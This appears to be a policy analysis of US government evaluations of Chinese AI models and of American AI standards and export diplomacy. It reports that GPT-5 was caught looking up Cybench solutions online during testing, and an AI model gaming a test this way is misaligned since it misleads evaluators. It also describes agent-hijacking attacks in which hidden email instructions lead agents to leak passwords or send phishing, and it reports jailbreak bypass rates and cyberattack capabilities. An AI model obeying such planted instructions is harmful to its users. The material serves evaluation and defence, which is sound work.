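The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark, and the gap was largest in cyber and software engineering. In December 2025 CAISI published percentage scores for eight of the benchmarks, along with those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer Chinese model:

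| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cyber | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Cyber | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU | Knowledge, many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
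| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

Cybench consists of 40 puzzles in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33.5 points on Cybench, but they were less than a point apart on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5's Cybench score is slightly too high, because NIST later found three instances of the model looking up a solution online. Subtracting three full tasks from its score would still leave it 26 points ahead.

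CAISI compared the cost of V3.1 with that of GPT-5 mini, an American model it chose for its similar performance. GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). MeriTalk reported this as DeepSeek costing 35 percent more, which understates the difference. If a job costs $65 on GPT-5 mini and $100 on V3.1, V3.1 is about 54 percent more expensive.

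An article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC objected that CAISI had relied on the prices developers charge for online access. Many customers run DeepSeek's models on their own computers instead, and DeepSeek already had newer, cheaper models that CAISI had not tested. Both points reasonably limit the finding, though companies that run the models themselves have to pay for the hardware.

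CAISI's security tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while doing its job. For example, a user asks an agent to sort their email, and one message contains instructions to send the user's password to a stranger. CAISI simulated such attacks and counted how often the agents followed the attacker's instructions. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to do so than those using frontier American models. Some of them ran malware or gave away login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails in 48 percent of attempts, while the American ones never did.

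CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. Lutnick described the evaluation results as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Axios reported that congressional supporters of banning DeepSeek from government devices cited the evaluation.

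### The ratio for political narratives

CAISI announced that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. It asked the models 190 politically sensitive questions, checked the answers against a list of such narratives, and scored each model by the average share of the listed narratives that its answers agreed with.

DeepSeek's models echoed 5 percent of the narratives in English and 12 percent in Chinese, while the American models echoed 2 to 3 percent (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The fourfold ratio comes from dividing 12 by 3. In English, DeepSeek's rate was about twice the American rate, with a range of 1.7 to 2.5 times.

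"Four times as many" describes the models' answers in Chinese much better than their answers in English. It also does not mean that most of DeepSeek's answers were propaganda, since even in Chinese the models repeated only 12 percent of the narratives CAISI was looking for. A small share can still matter if it is concentrated on subjects such as Taiwan, where a student may have no reason to doubt a confident answer, but the ratio does not show whether it was.

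In June 2025, China Media Project (2025), which studies Chinese media, cited data from an independent test by the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released. It often answered questions about China with standard government phrases. In December, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

### The five later evaluations

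CAISI's later reports are narrower than the DeepSeek evaluation, and only one of them includes the political test.

| Date of report | Model | Developer | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Capability, political narratives, adoption |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Capability, cost |
| July 8, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Capability, hijacking, safeguards |
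| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Cyber, jointly with Britain |
| September 17, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Cyber |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That summary is a little harsh, since the model scored almost 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and beat every American model in the comparison on the mathematics benchmark SMT 2025.

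Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its list of questions and narratives, so these scores are not comparable with those from September. Kimi had also attracted few users, with only a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as R1 had at the same point.

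For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) introduced a way to express the American lead in months. It used item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of differing difficulty. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit the successes and failures, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It then converts them to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, the formula predicts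 that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 matching American models that were only two months old. The choice of benchmarks therefore accounts for about six months of the eight-month gap. DeepSeek had chosen which results to report, while CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the scores. The largest differences appeared on tests DeepSeek had not used. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

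V4's performance was uneven, which a single capability score does not show. It came within three points of GPT-5.5 on each of the three mathematics tests but scored less than half as much on a set of difficult hacking puzzles. The eight-month figure would therefore be of little use to a school choosing an AI model to tutor mathematics.

V4 also reversed the earlier finding on cost. It was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more.

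CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), reversed another finding. It describes a private test, HijackEval, in which an agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, chose the most effective ones, and ran those on new examples. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI had called DeepSeek "far more susceptible" in 2025, but that phrase no longer fairly described Chinese models in general.

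GLM-5.2 did worse at refusing harmful work. It refused most of 30 requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, but it refused none of the ten technical tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

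*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent, above GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But it never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on about 20 of the flaws.

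The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so a real company's network would be harder to break into. K3's overall cyber score is also based only on ExploitBench, because the testers published within a week.

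Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. CAISI's September assessment ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and that the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison with Claude deserves some caution.

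Testers with less at stake support the main finding about GLM-5.3's abilities. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular saw the model complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai's own figures placed GLM-5.3 behind only two American models on ExploitBench.

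### How the gap changed

CAISI's estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the American lead shrank during 2026. In April, V4 matched an American model released eight months earlier. In June, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, and in cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6, then four months old.

The change from eight months to six may reflect small differences in scores. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on most shared benchmarks. GLM-5.2 led by about seven points on the hacking puzzles and was slightly behind on PortBench. Yet CAISI matched one model with GPT-5 and the other with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months apart. CAISI also changed some of the benchmarks between the two reports.

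Other estimates of the gap vary widely. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China 3 to 12 months behind, according to the Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a performance gap of around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

The gap between two models can be accurately described as both 3 percent and several months, because easy tests make the percentage look small. Two models that score 97 and 100 on an easy test look nearly equal, but one may solve twice as many tasks as the other on a harder test. Anyone quoting a single percentage should therefore say which tests it comes from.

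By November 2026, even critics of Chinese AI in Congress no longer described it as far behind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American businesses were adopting Chinese models. It also argued that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. CAISI's benchmarks cannot test that claim because they measure a model's capabilities, not how it acquired them.

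### Objections to the comparisons

The DeepSeek headlines depended on which American models CAISI chose. GPT-5 and Opus 4 were closed models available only through hosted services, so a hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers could not use either. The only American model in CAISI's comparison that it could use was gpt-oss. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the December table, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. For that hospital, Lutnick's statement that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" was wrong on most measures of capability.

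The selection also left out xAI's Grok. MeriTalk pointed out that Grok had generated misinformation and hateful language, and that no studies had found the same of the four models CAISI used. Including Grok might have worsened the American average. CAISI's results are therefore good evidence about those four models but weaker evidence about American AI as a whole.

The security tests have a related problem. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but it reached the closed American models through their developers' services. Those services can include safeguards outside the model, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous requests before they reach it. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left these safeguards on for the American models in the security and safeguard tests and added none to the Chinese models. The results therefore cannot show which developer trained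 its model to be safer.

CAISI disclosed this and sensibly explained that a company running a downloaded model would receive it in that form. It also warned that the results might differ on Z.ai's own service. Extra safeguards would not solve the underlying problem, since anyone who downloads a model can leave them out and can even remove its trained tendency to refuse. But CAISI's figures may be misleading for people who use a Chinese company's app.

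In the GLM-5.2 capability tests, by contrast, CAISI switched off the American models' extra safeguards to measure their full ability. Each choice suits its test. But an ordinary customer cannot buy a model with both the full hacking ability of the unprotected version and the caution of the protected one, which is what the two sets of results seem to describe when read together.

Scoring political narratives involves harder judgements, because American officials must decide which statements belong on the list and which are misleading. Some cases are easy, such as a denial that soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, but others concern disputed interpretations of history or law. CAISI also treats the score as a measure of censorship, but a model that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings repeats no talking points, so it could score well while censoring the subject completely. Because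 CAISI looked only for Chinese government narratives, its test cannot show that American models are politically neutral.

Ozerov (2026) ran a broader test for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, and reported it in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions in several languages, varied the information they had about the user, and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, favoured government authority, or described the government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective", wording that at least makes the viewpoint behind the scores explicit.

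Some Chinese models openly criticised their government. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and listed documented abuses. This fits CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, and is a good reason not to apply DeepSeek's 2025 results to every Chinese model.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found through testing that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's guidance of public opinion. If that result holds generally, a European company could unintentionally pass on Chinese government narratives, even after adapting the model for its own customers.

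CAISI's mandate also includes looking for backdoors, but neither its summary of the DeepSeek findings nor its GLM-5.2 report contains a result on them. The House committee warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A model with a backdoor could pass thousands of tests that never trigger it, so the lack of a reported backdoor is only weak evidence that none exists.

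### Whether CAISI can judge its rivals fairly

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit was still responsible in November 2026 for both assessing adversaries' systems and securing American dominance in standards. Those duties give it a motive to publish bad news about Chinese models and to choose comparisons that make them look worse.

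Lutnick's statement on DeepSeek strengthened that suspicion. He said the evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", although DeepSeek was the only foreign company whose models CAISI had tested. He also credited the department with "setting the standards", but the evaluation did not set any standards.

CAISI's later work seems fairer. It reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its closest American competitor and that no known attack in its collection could hijack GLM-5.2. An agency concerned only with promoting American products would have had little reason to publish either result. CAISI also repeated some of the Chinese developers' own tests to check that it had set up the models correctly, and it used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5 to 10 percent lower.

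Outsiders can check only some of this work. Britain's institute took part in the Kimi K3 tests, and Irregular and Japan's institute examined GLM-5.3 separately. But nobody outside the government can easily repeat PortBench or HijackEval, because CAISI keeps them private. The record supports trusting CAISI's measurements more than the political statements that accompany them. The most useful safeguard would be for an institute in another country to run the private tests on the same models and publish its results, including any that differ from CAISI's.

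### From a test to a standard

A test can become a standard if other people can run it, get consistent results and agree on how to interpret them. For HijackEval, CAISI would have to describe the simulated office, how to choose attacks, what counts as a successful hijacking, and how many times to repeat each attempt. Laboratories in several countries could then run the test on the same model. If their results agreed, NIST could prepare a zero draft, and American companies could ask ANSI to propose it to SC 42.

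A standard could specify how to build and score a hijacking test without publishing the attacks, just as a driving test has public rules but an undisclosed route. NIST is already developing ways to keep test material hidden. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on a programme that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

The center has also published more general guidance that could inform standards. NIST lists AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment. A draft on measuring "uplift", or how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. The international network of government testers that the United States helped found in 2024 has published a list of measurement practices and open questions. These documents address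 problems that a committee would have to settle before it could adopt a test of Chinese models, though none of them is such a test.

A test can gain force more quickly through government purchasing or regulation. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate models before they join USAi, the government's AI platform. A hijacking test could become a condition of joining USAi without SC 42 ever discussing it. The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also suggested, in a passage on building an "evaluations ecosystem", that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI.

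As of early December 2026, no standards body appears to have taken up any of CAISI's tests of Chinese models. The hijacking test is the most likely to be adopted, since Chinese companies also need agents that ignore an attacker's instructions, and their experts would have little reason to oppose a sound method. The political test has almost no chance, because China would have a vote in SC 42 and would never accept an American list of its own misleading statements. China is also writing its own tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. The two governments could compare methods on those subjects if they wanted to.

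## How the United States pursued the plan abroad, August 2025 to December 2026

The AI Action Plan told the State and Commerce departments to argue for American approaches in international bodies, but left the method to them. They could work on drafts and votes inside the standards bodies, and could also help American companies sell so much technology that other countries adopted its formats and practices without a vote. Trump signed an executive order for the sales effort on the day the plan came out. There was no separate order for the work in standards bodies, much of which fell to NIST.

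### NIST's strategy of September 2025

NIST published its *Strategy for American Technology Leadership in the 21st Century* on September 2, 2025. The strategy opens by describing "a battle for global leadership" in emerging technologies but never names China. One of its four priorities is to "Bolster American Leadership in Standards". The others are researching AI and related technologies, bringing discoveries to market, and modernising NIST's laboratories.

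NIST promised to keep championing an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" to international standards. It also sought more American leadership in standards bodies, science-based standards that promote trade, and better coordination among federal agencies, aims that would also have fit the 2023 strategy. But the 2025 strategy justified the effort by its benefits to American companies, prosperity and trade, whereas the 2024 plan had stressed human rights and wider participation.

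The private sector had its own strategy, the United States Standards Strategy, which NIST called "well aligned" with the government's. In it, ANSI (2025) warned that without strong American engagement, other countries would produce standards that disadvantage American industry. On this account, the problem is American absence more than Chinese misconduct. If that is right, the remedy is to send more engineers to more standards meetings, but NIST's strategy sets no budget or target for doing so.

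NIST filled one of its vacancies, the post of director of its Standards Coordination Office. The office had only an acting head in June 2025, but a year later, slides on the agency's standards work listed Dana Leaman as director (Evans and Leaman 2026). Her co-presenter, Heather Evans, was NIST's senior adviser for economic security.

### Zero drafts

NIST's most concrete contribution is its zero drafts, preliminary texts that it gives to private standards bodies. It began the pilot project in spring 2025, before the action plan. NIST later gave this existing work a new purpose by listing zero drafts under the plan's action on Chinese influence.

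The project addresses a weakness in standards-making. A committee usually starts from the proposer's draft, and a hospital or small software company can rarely spare someone to write one. NIST collects comments from such organisations first, so their concerns can enter the draft before the committee meets.

One of the early topics was testing, evaluation, verification and validation, on which NIST published an outline for public comment in July 2025. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it works for its intended use. Suppose a hospital buys software that summarises patients' notes. Verification might show that every summary lists the patient's current medicines, as the contract requires. Validation might still show that doctors miss warnings because the summaries put them in the last line. The outline was for a general framework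 to help organisations plan such tests, with no pass mark for any particular product.

To turn an outline like this into an international standard, NIST must still write the full text and find a standards body willing to take it. If that body is SC 42, NIST must also persuade the American advisory group to support the proposal before ANSI submits it and the usual votes and drafting begin. A proposal that went to its first vote in January 2027 could still be unfinished in early 2030.

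NIST would have the advantage of writing the first draft but could not dictate the final text. A zero draft is therefore a sensible way to increase American influence, though not to achieve "dominance". It would counter a Chinese proposal only if other countries thought the American draft was better.

### Standards for AI agents

Speed matters more for AI agents because they need shared interfaces. If a company's agent books a flight, the airline's system has to identify the agent and check who authorised it and how much it may spend.

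In January 2026 CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its questions covered agent hijacking and agents that cause harm without an attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. The second problem is close to loss of control, which was not on Lutnick's list of tasks. In February CAISI announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative with three strands: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Another part of NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and limit what they are allowed to do.

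American companies had already released protocols for AI systems. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, in November 2024. Google released Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different developers communicate, in April 2025. Both later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects.

Open protocols such as the Model Context Protocol support the action plan's claim that a large ecosystem can set standards, since developers adopted them before any formal committee had approved an alternative. But the American government does not control the Model Context Protocol, and Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, have adopted it too. Open protocols spread because competitors can use them freely, so their success gives Washington little leverage over those competitors. The United States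 still benefits if the alternative is the series of national standards for agents that China is translating for its neighbours. CAISI may help most by making the open protocols secure enough that foreign governments are willing to rely on them.

### American posts and votes in SC 42 and the ITU

The United States already held SC 42's top positions before the 2025 policy, so it had little to gain in the committee's leadership. ANSI has run the secretariat since the committee's creation in 2017, and Diab has chaired the committee since 2018. ISO does not routinely publish how each country voted on a draft, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether American delegates have opposed more Chinese proposals since the action plan.

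The record is clearer at the ITU because its members are governments and they hold elections in public. Its secretary-general, the American Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won the post in 2022 with the Biden administration's support. The Trump administration nominated her again, and its diplomatic note to the ITU enclosed a letter from Rubio. She received 164 of 173 votes in November 2026 at the ITU conference in Doha, which is held every four years, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

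The United States also won seats on the 48-member Council, which controls the agency's budget, and on the 12-member Radio Regulations Board, which settles disputes over airwaves and satellites. China won seats on both too. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) described the elections as a victory for democracies. Candidates from Estonia, France and Japan won the three director posts, a Bahraini became deputy secretary-general, and Russia won no posts or seats. Alexander, formerly the US government's chief career official on internet governance, observed that Europe and the Trump administration were cooperating at the ITU despite their strained relations elsewhere.

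This is the best evidence that the administration can still win support in an international body, but it is weaker evidence that it can do so on AI standards. Bogdan-Martin was an incumbent without a challenger, and a secretary-general serves all the members, so she cannot approve a Recommendation or block a Chinese one. Japan's Seizo Onoe, the director of the standardization bureau, is closer to that work, but governments and companies decide on the texts in study groups. Chinese editors wrote many of the ITU's surveillance texts in those groups, and the number of American engineers there does not increase because of an election in Doha.

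### The American proposal on the ITU's AI resolution

The administration also asked the Doha conference to rewrite the ITU's main resolution on AI. Governments had adopted that resolution, *Resolution 214* (2022), in Bucharest, working from proposals by the United States and Canada and by European governments. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, by the telecommunications specialist Anthony Rutkowski, describes three changes the administration wanted: replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", dropping references to shared concerns, and prohibiting ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

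The change of term would have caused practical trouble because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while most people take it to mean a system far more capable than any human. A government that read the term in its ordinary sense might think the resolution did not apply to software that routes phone calls. SC 42's standard for AI vocabulary, which China has adopted, does not use "super intelligence" to mean all AI. NIST had listed agreed terminology among the most urgent topics in 2024, but the United States was now asking other countries to move away from a shared vocabulary.

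A ban on governance and ethics work would have a less certain effect on China. The administration could argue that the ITU should keep to technical matters and leave politics to governments, which would deny Beijing a UN forum for its views on AI. But China Telecom's facial recognition draft was written as a technical text, and it stalled after critics raised its social effects. If delegates could no longer discuss ethics, the next such draft might pass more easily. A broader reading of the ban could instead keep the ITU from writing any AI standard with consequences for public policy. The result would depend on the ban's wording and on who interpreted it.

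Five other proposals to change the resolution came from the African, European and Arab groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam together. Rutkowski called these modest.

The conference ended on November 27. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. The agreed priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability, which fits the American preference for technical work. The public cannot yet check whether the United States got its ban or its new term, because the ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users.

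### How an American export package is put together

The second route began on July 23, 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. According to a Federal Register notice, the order's aims include reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". It directed the Commerce Department to set up a programme and invite groups of companies to propose full-stack AI packages for foreign buyers.

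The Department of Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 by asking for public comments. In March 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) quoted Under Secretary William Kimmitt as saying that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". The department accepted proposals from April 1 to June 30 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026).

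An "anchor" company starts a proposal by organising a consortium of firms that can together supply every layer of a working AI system. According to Steptoe, a law firm, the Commerce Secretary evaluates each proposal in consultation with the secretaries of State, War (the administration's name for Defense) and Energy and the president's science adviser. If Commerce approves, American officials present the package abroad as a standing offer.

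The consortium may also receive government advocacy, priority review of export licences, coordination among agencies and referrals for financing, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. A referral does not guarantee a loan, and a licence given priority review may still be refused. Still, priority review could be valuable to a consortium that sells advanced chips, because a delay of several months can lose the sale.

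### The "standards" inside a package

The U.S. Department of Commerce promised that the programme would help build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". The trade lawyer Swanson also lists standards as a separate component of a package, as the action plan did.

The executive order's own list is different. Its five layers are computing hardware and related services, data pipelines and labelling, AI models, security measures, and applications. A consortium therefore does not have to supply a separate set of American standards. The standards come with the products, and many of them may not be American. For a package sold to a foreign health ministry, the layers might look like this:

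| Layer | What the ministry buys | Likely source of its standards |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and cloud | Chips, servers and networking | The chipmaker's programming tools, which may be a de facto standard |
| Data | Software for preparing and labelling X-rays | ISO/IEC 5259-4 or the supplier's own method |
| Models | A model that reads the X-rays | The developer's interface and formats |
| Security | Controls on access to the servers and model | US licence conditions, NIST guidance and international standards |
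| Applications | A program for doctors | The buyer's health laws and hospital formats |

An American package could thus rely on ISO/IEC 5259-4, the data quality standard that China led, or include a supplier certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which China has adopted. Neither would mean the programme had failed, since international standards make a product easier to sell, but both would make it harder to treat exports and standards as the same contest. The parts most likely to become de facto standards are the programming tools and model interfaces, which belong to companies. The government has the most influence over security, through its licence conditions.

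### Applications, selections and deals

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications from companies for the AI export program, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce official, called the effort "a race America has to win".

In November the department selected 33 consortia under the programme's new name, the American SI Exports Program. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reports that 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Several companies lead more than one consortium. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce is also on the list. If each consortium made one application, Commerce accepted about 42 percent of the applications.

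Selection brings a consortium federal support but not an export contract, so the number of foreign governments that buy from the 33 consortia will be a better measure of the programme than the number selected. Commerce also set November 30 as the opening date for a second route, for groups formed around a specific foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, which should make sales easier but weakens the original argument for a full stack. A ministry that buys only American servers can run a Chinese open-weight model on them, unless its licence or contract forbids this.

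Some large deals came before the programme had selected any package. In November 2025 Commerce authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It used its control of chip exports to require both companies to meet American security and reporting conditions, without going through a consortium or a standards committee.

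This supports a criticism published in June. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft, and warns against a vehicle for approving "deals industry would pursue anyway". Microsoft and Salesforce were selling their services around the world long before 2026. To show that the programme made a difference, Commerce would need to go beyond counting consortia and identify a sale that a Chinese supplier would otherwise have won, or a country that could not have afforded the American offer without help.

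The administration has kept adding to the effort. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a planned center that would be the main national gateway for these exports. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that in August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade with allies in AI-related materials.

### The United Nations and the India summit

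American diplomats welcomed foreign customers but were much less open to international rules. In September 2025 Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

The United States lost the first big vote after that, in February 2026, when the General Assembly approved the members of a 40-person scientific panel on AI's effects and risks. AP reported that the vote was overwhelming, over strong US objections. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China. The panel studies evidence and cannot approve standards, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the panel was calling for a global governance framework and shared standards.

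At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi the following week, Kratsios, who led the American delegation, again said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and central control would slow AI adoption, and that countries could best protect their independence by using the best technology available. The administration used the summit to promote AI exports and announced that the Peace Corps, the government's overseas volunteer service, would send people with technical skills to help partner countries adopt American AI.

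Yet the United States, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. The text was easy to accept because it emphasised access to AI and voluntary cooperation and imposed no obligations. The endorsement shows that the administration objected to particular kinds of international agreement, and was willing to join China in endorsing a text that created no new authority.

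By November 2026, Washington also had more support in opposing a UN text. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI. The United States and the European Union had both objected to the draft.

| Date | Decision | American position | Result |
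|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused to sign | More than 60 countries signed |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel | Voted against | Approved, 117 to 2 |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Endorsed | More than 80 countries endorsed |
| November 2026 | ITU secretary-general | Nominated the winner | 164 of 173 votes |
| November 2026 | UN committee draft on AI governance | Objected | Approved, 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions |

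The United States was nearly alone when it opposed a panel of scientists, but it was in a large minority in November, when the EU also had doubts about a text on the UN's role. The two UN votes concerned different proposals, so the better result in November does not prove that American diplomacy had improved.

### The testing network and agreements with allies

In December 2025 the members of the network of government testers that the United States had helped to found renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name drops "safety", as the American and British institutes had done, and describes the members' joint work fairly accurately. CAISI stayed in the network, although Lutnick's list of tasks had omitted cooperation with it.

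The administration also signed technology agreements with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. All three provide for CAISI to work with its counterpart in the other country, including on the measurement science behind AI standards. This cooperation is the part of the policy closest to the approach before 2025. If American, British, Japanese and Korean testers use the same method to measure whether an attacker can hijack an agent, a proposal based on that method would start with four likely votes in SC 42.

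The British agreement also showed a weakness of linking such work to trade. Washington suspended it in December 2025 because of disagreements over broader trade terms. Researchers can usually keep talking during such a dispute, but a government planning years of joint standards work has to consider that an argument about food imports or digital taxes could interrupt it.

### Withdrawals from international organisations

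Meanwhile, the administration was leaving many of the bodies where governments discuss AI. On July 22, 2025, the day before it published the action plan, it announced that it would withdraw from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO's members had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026.

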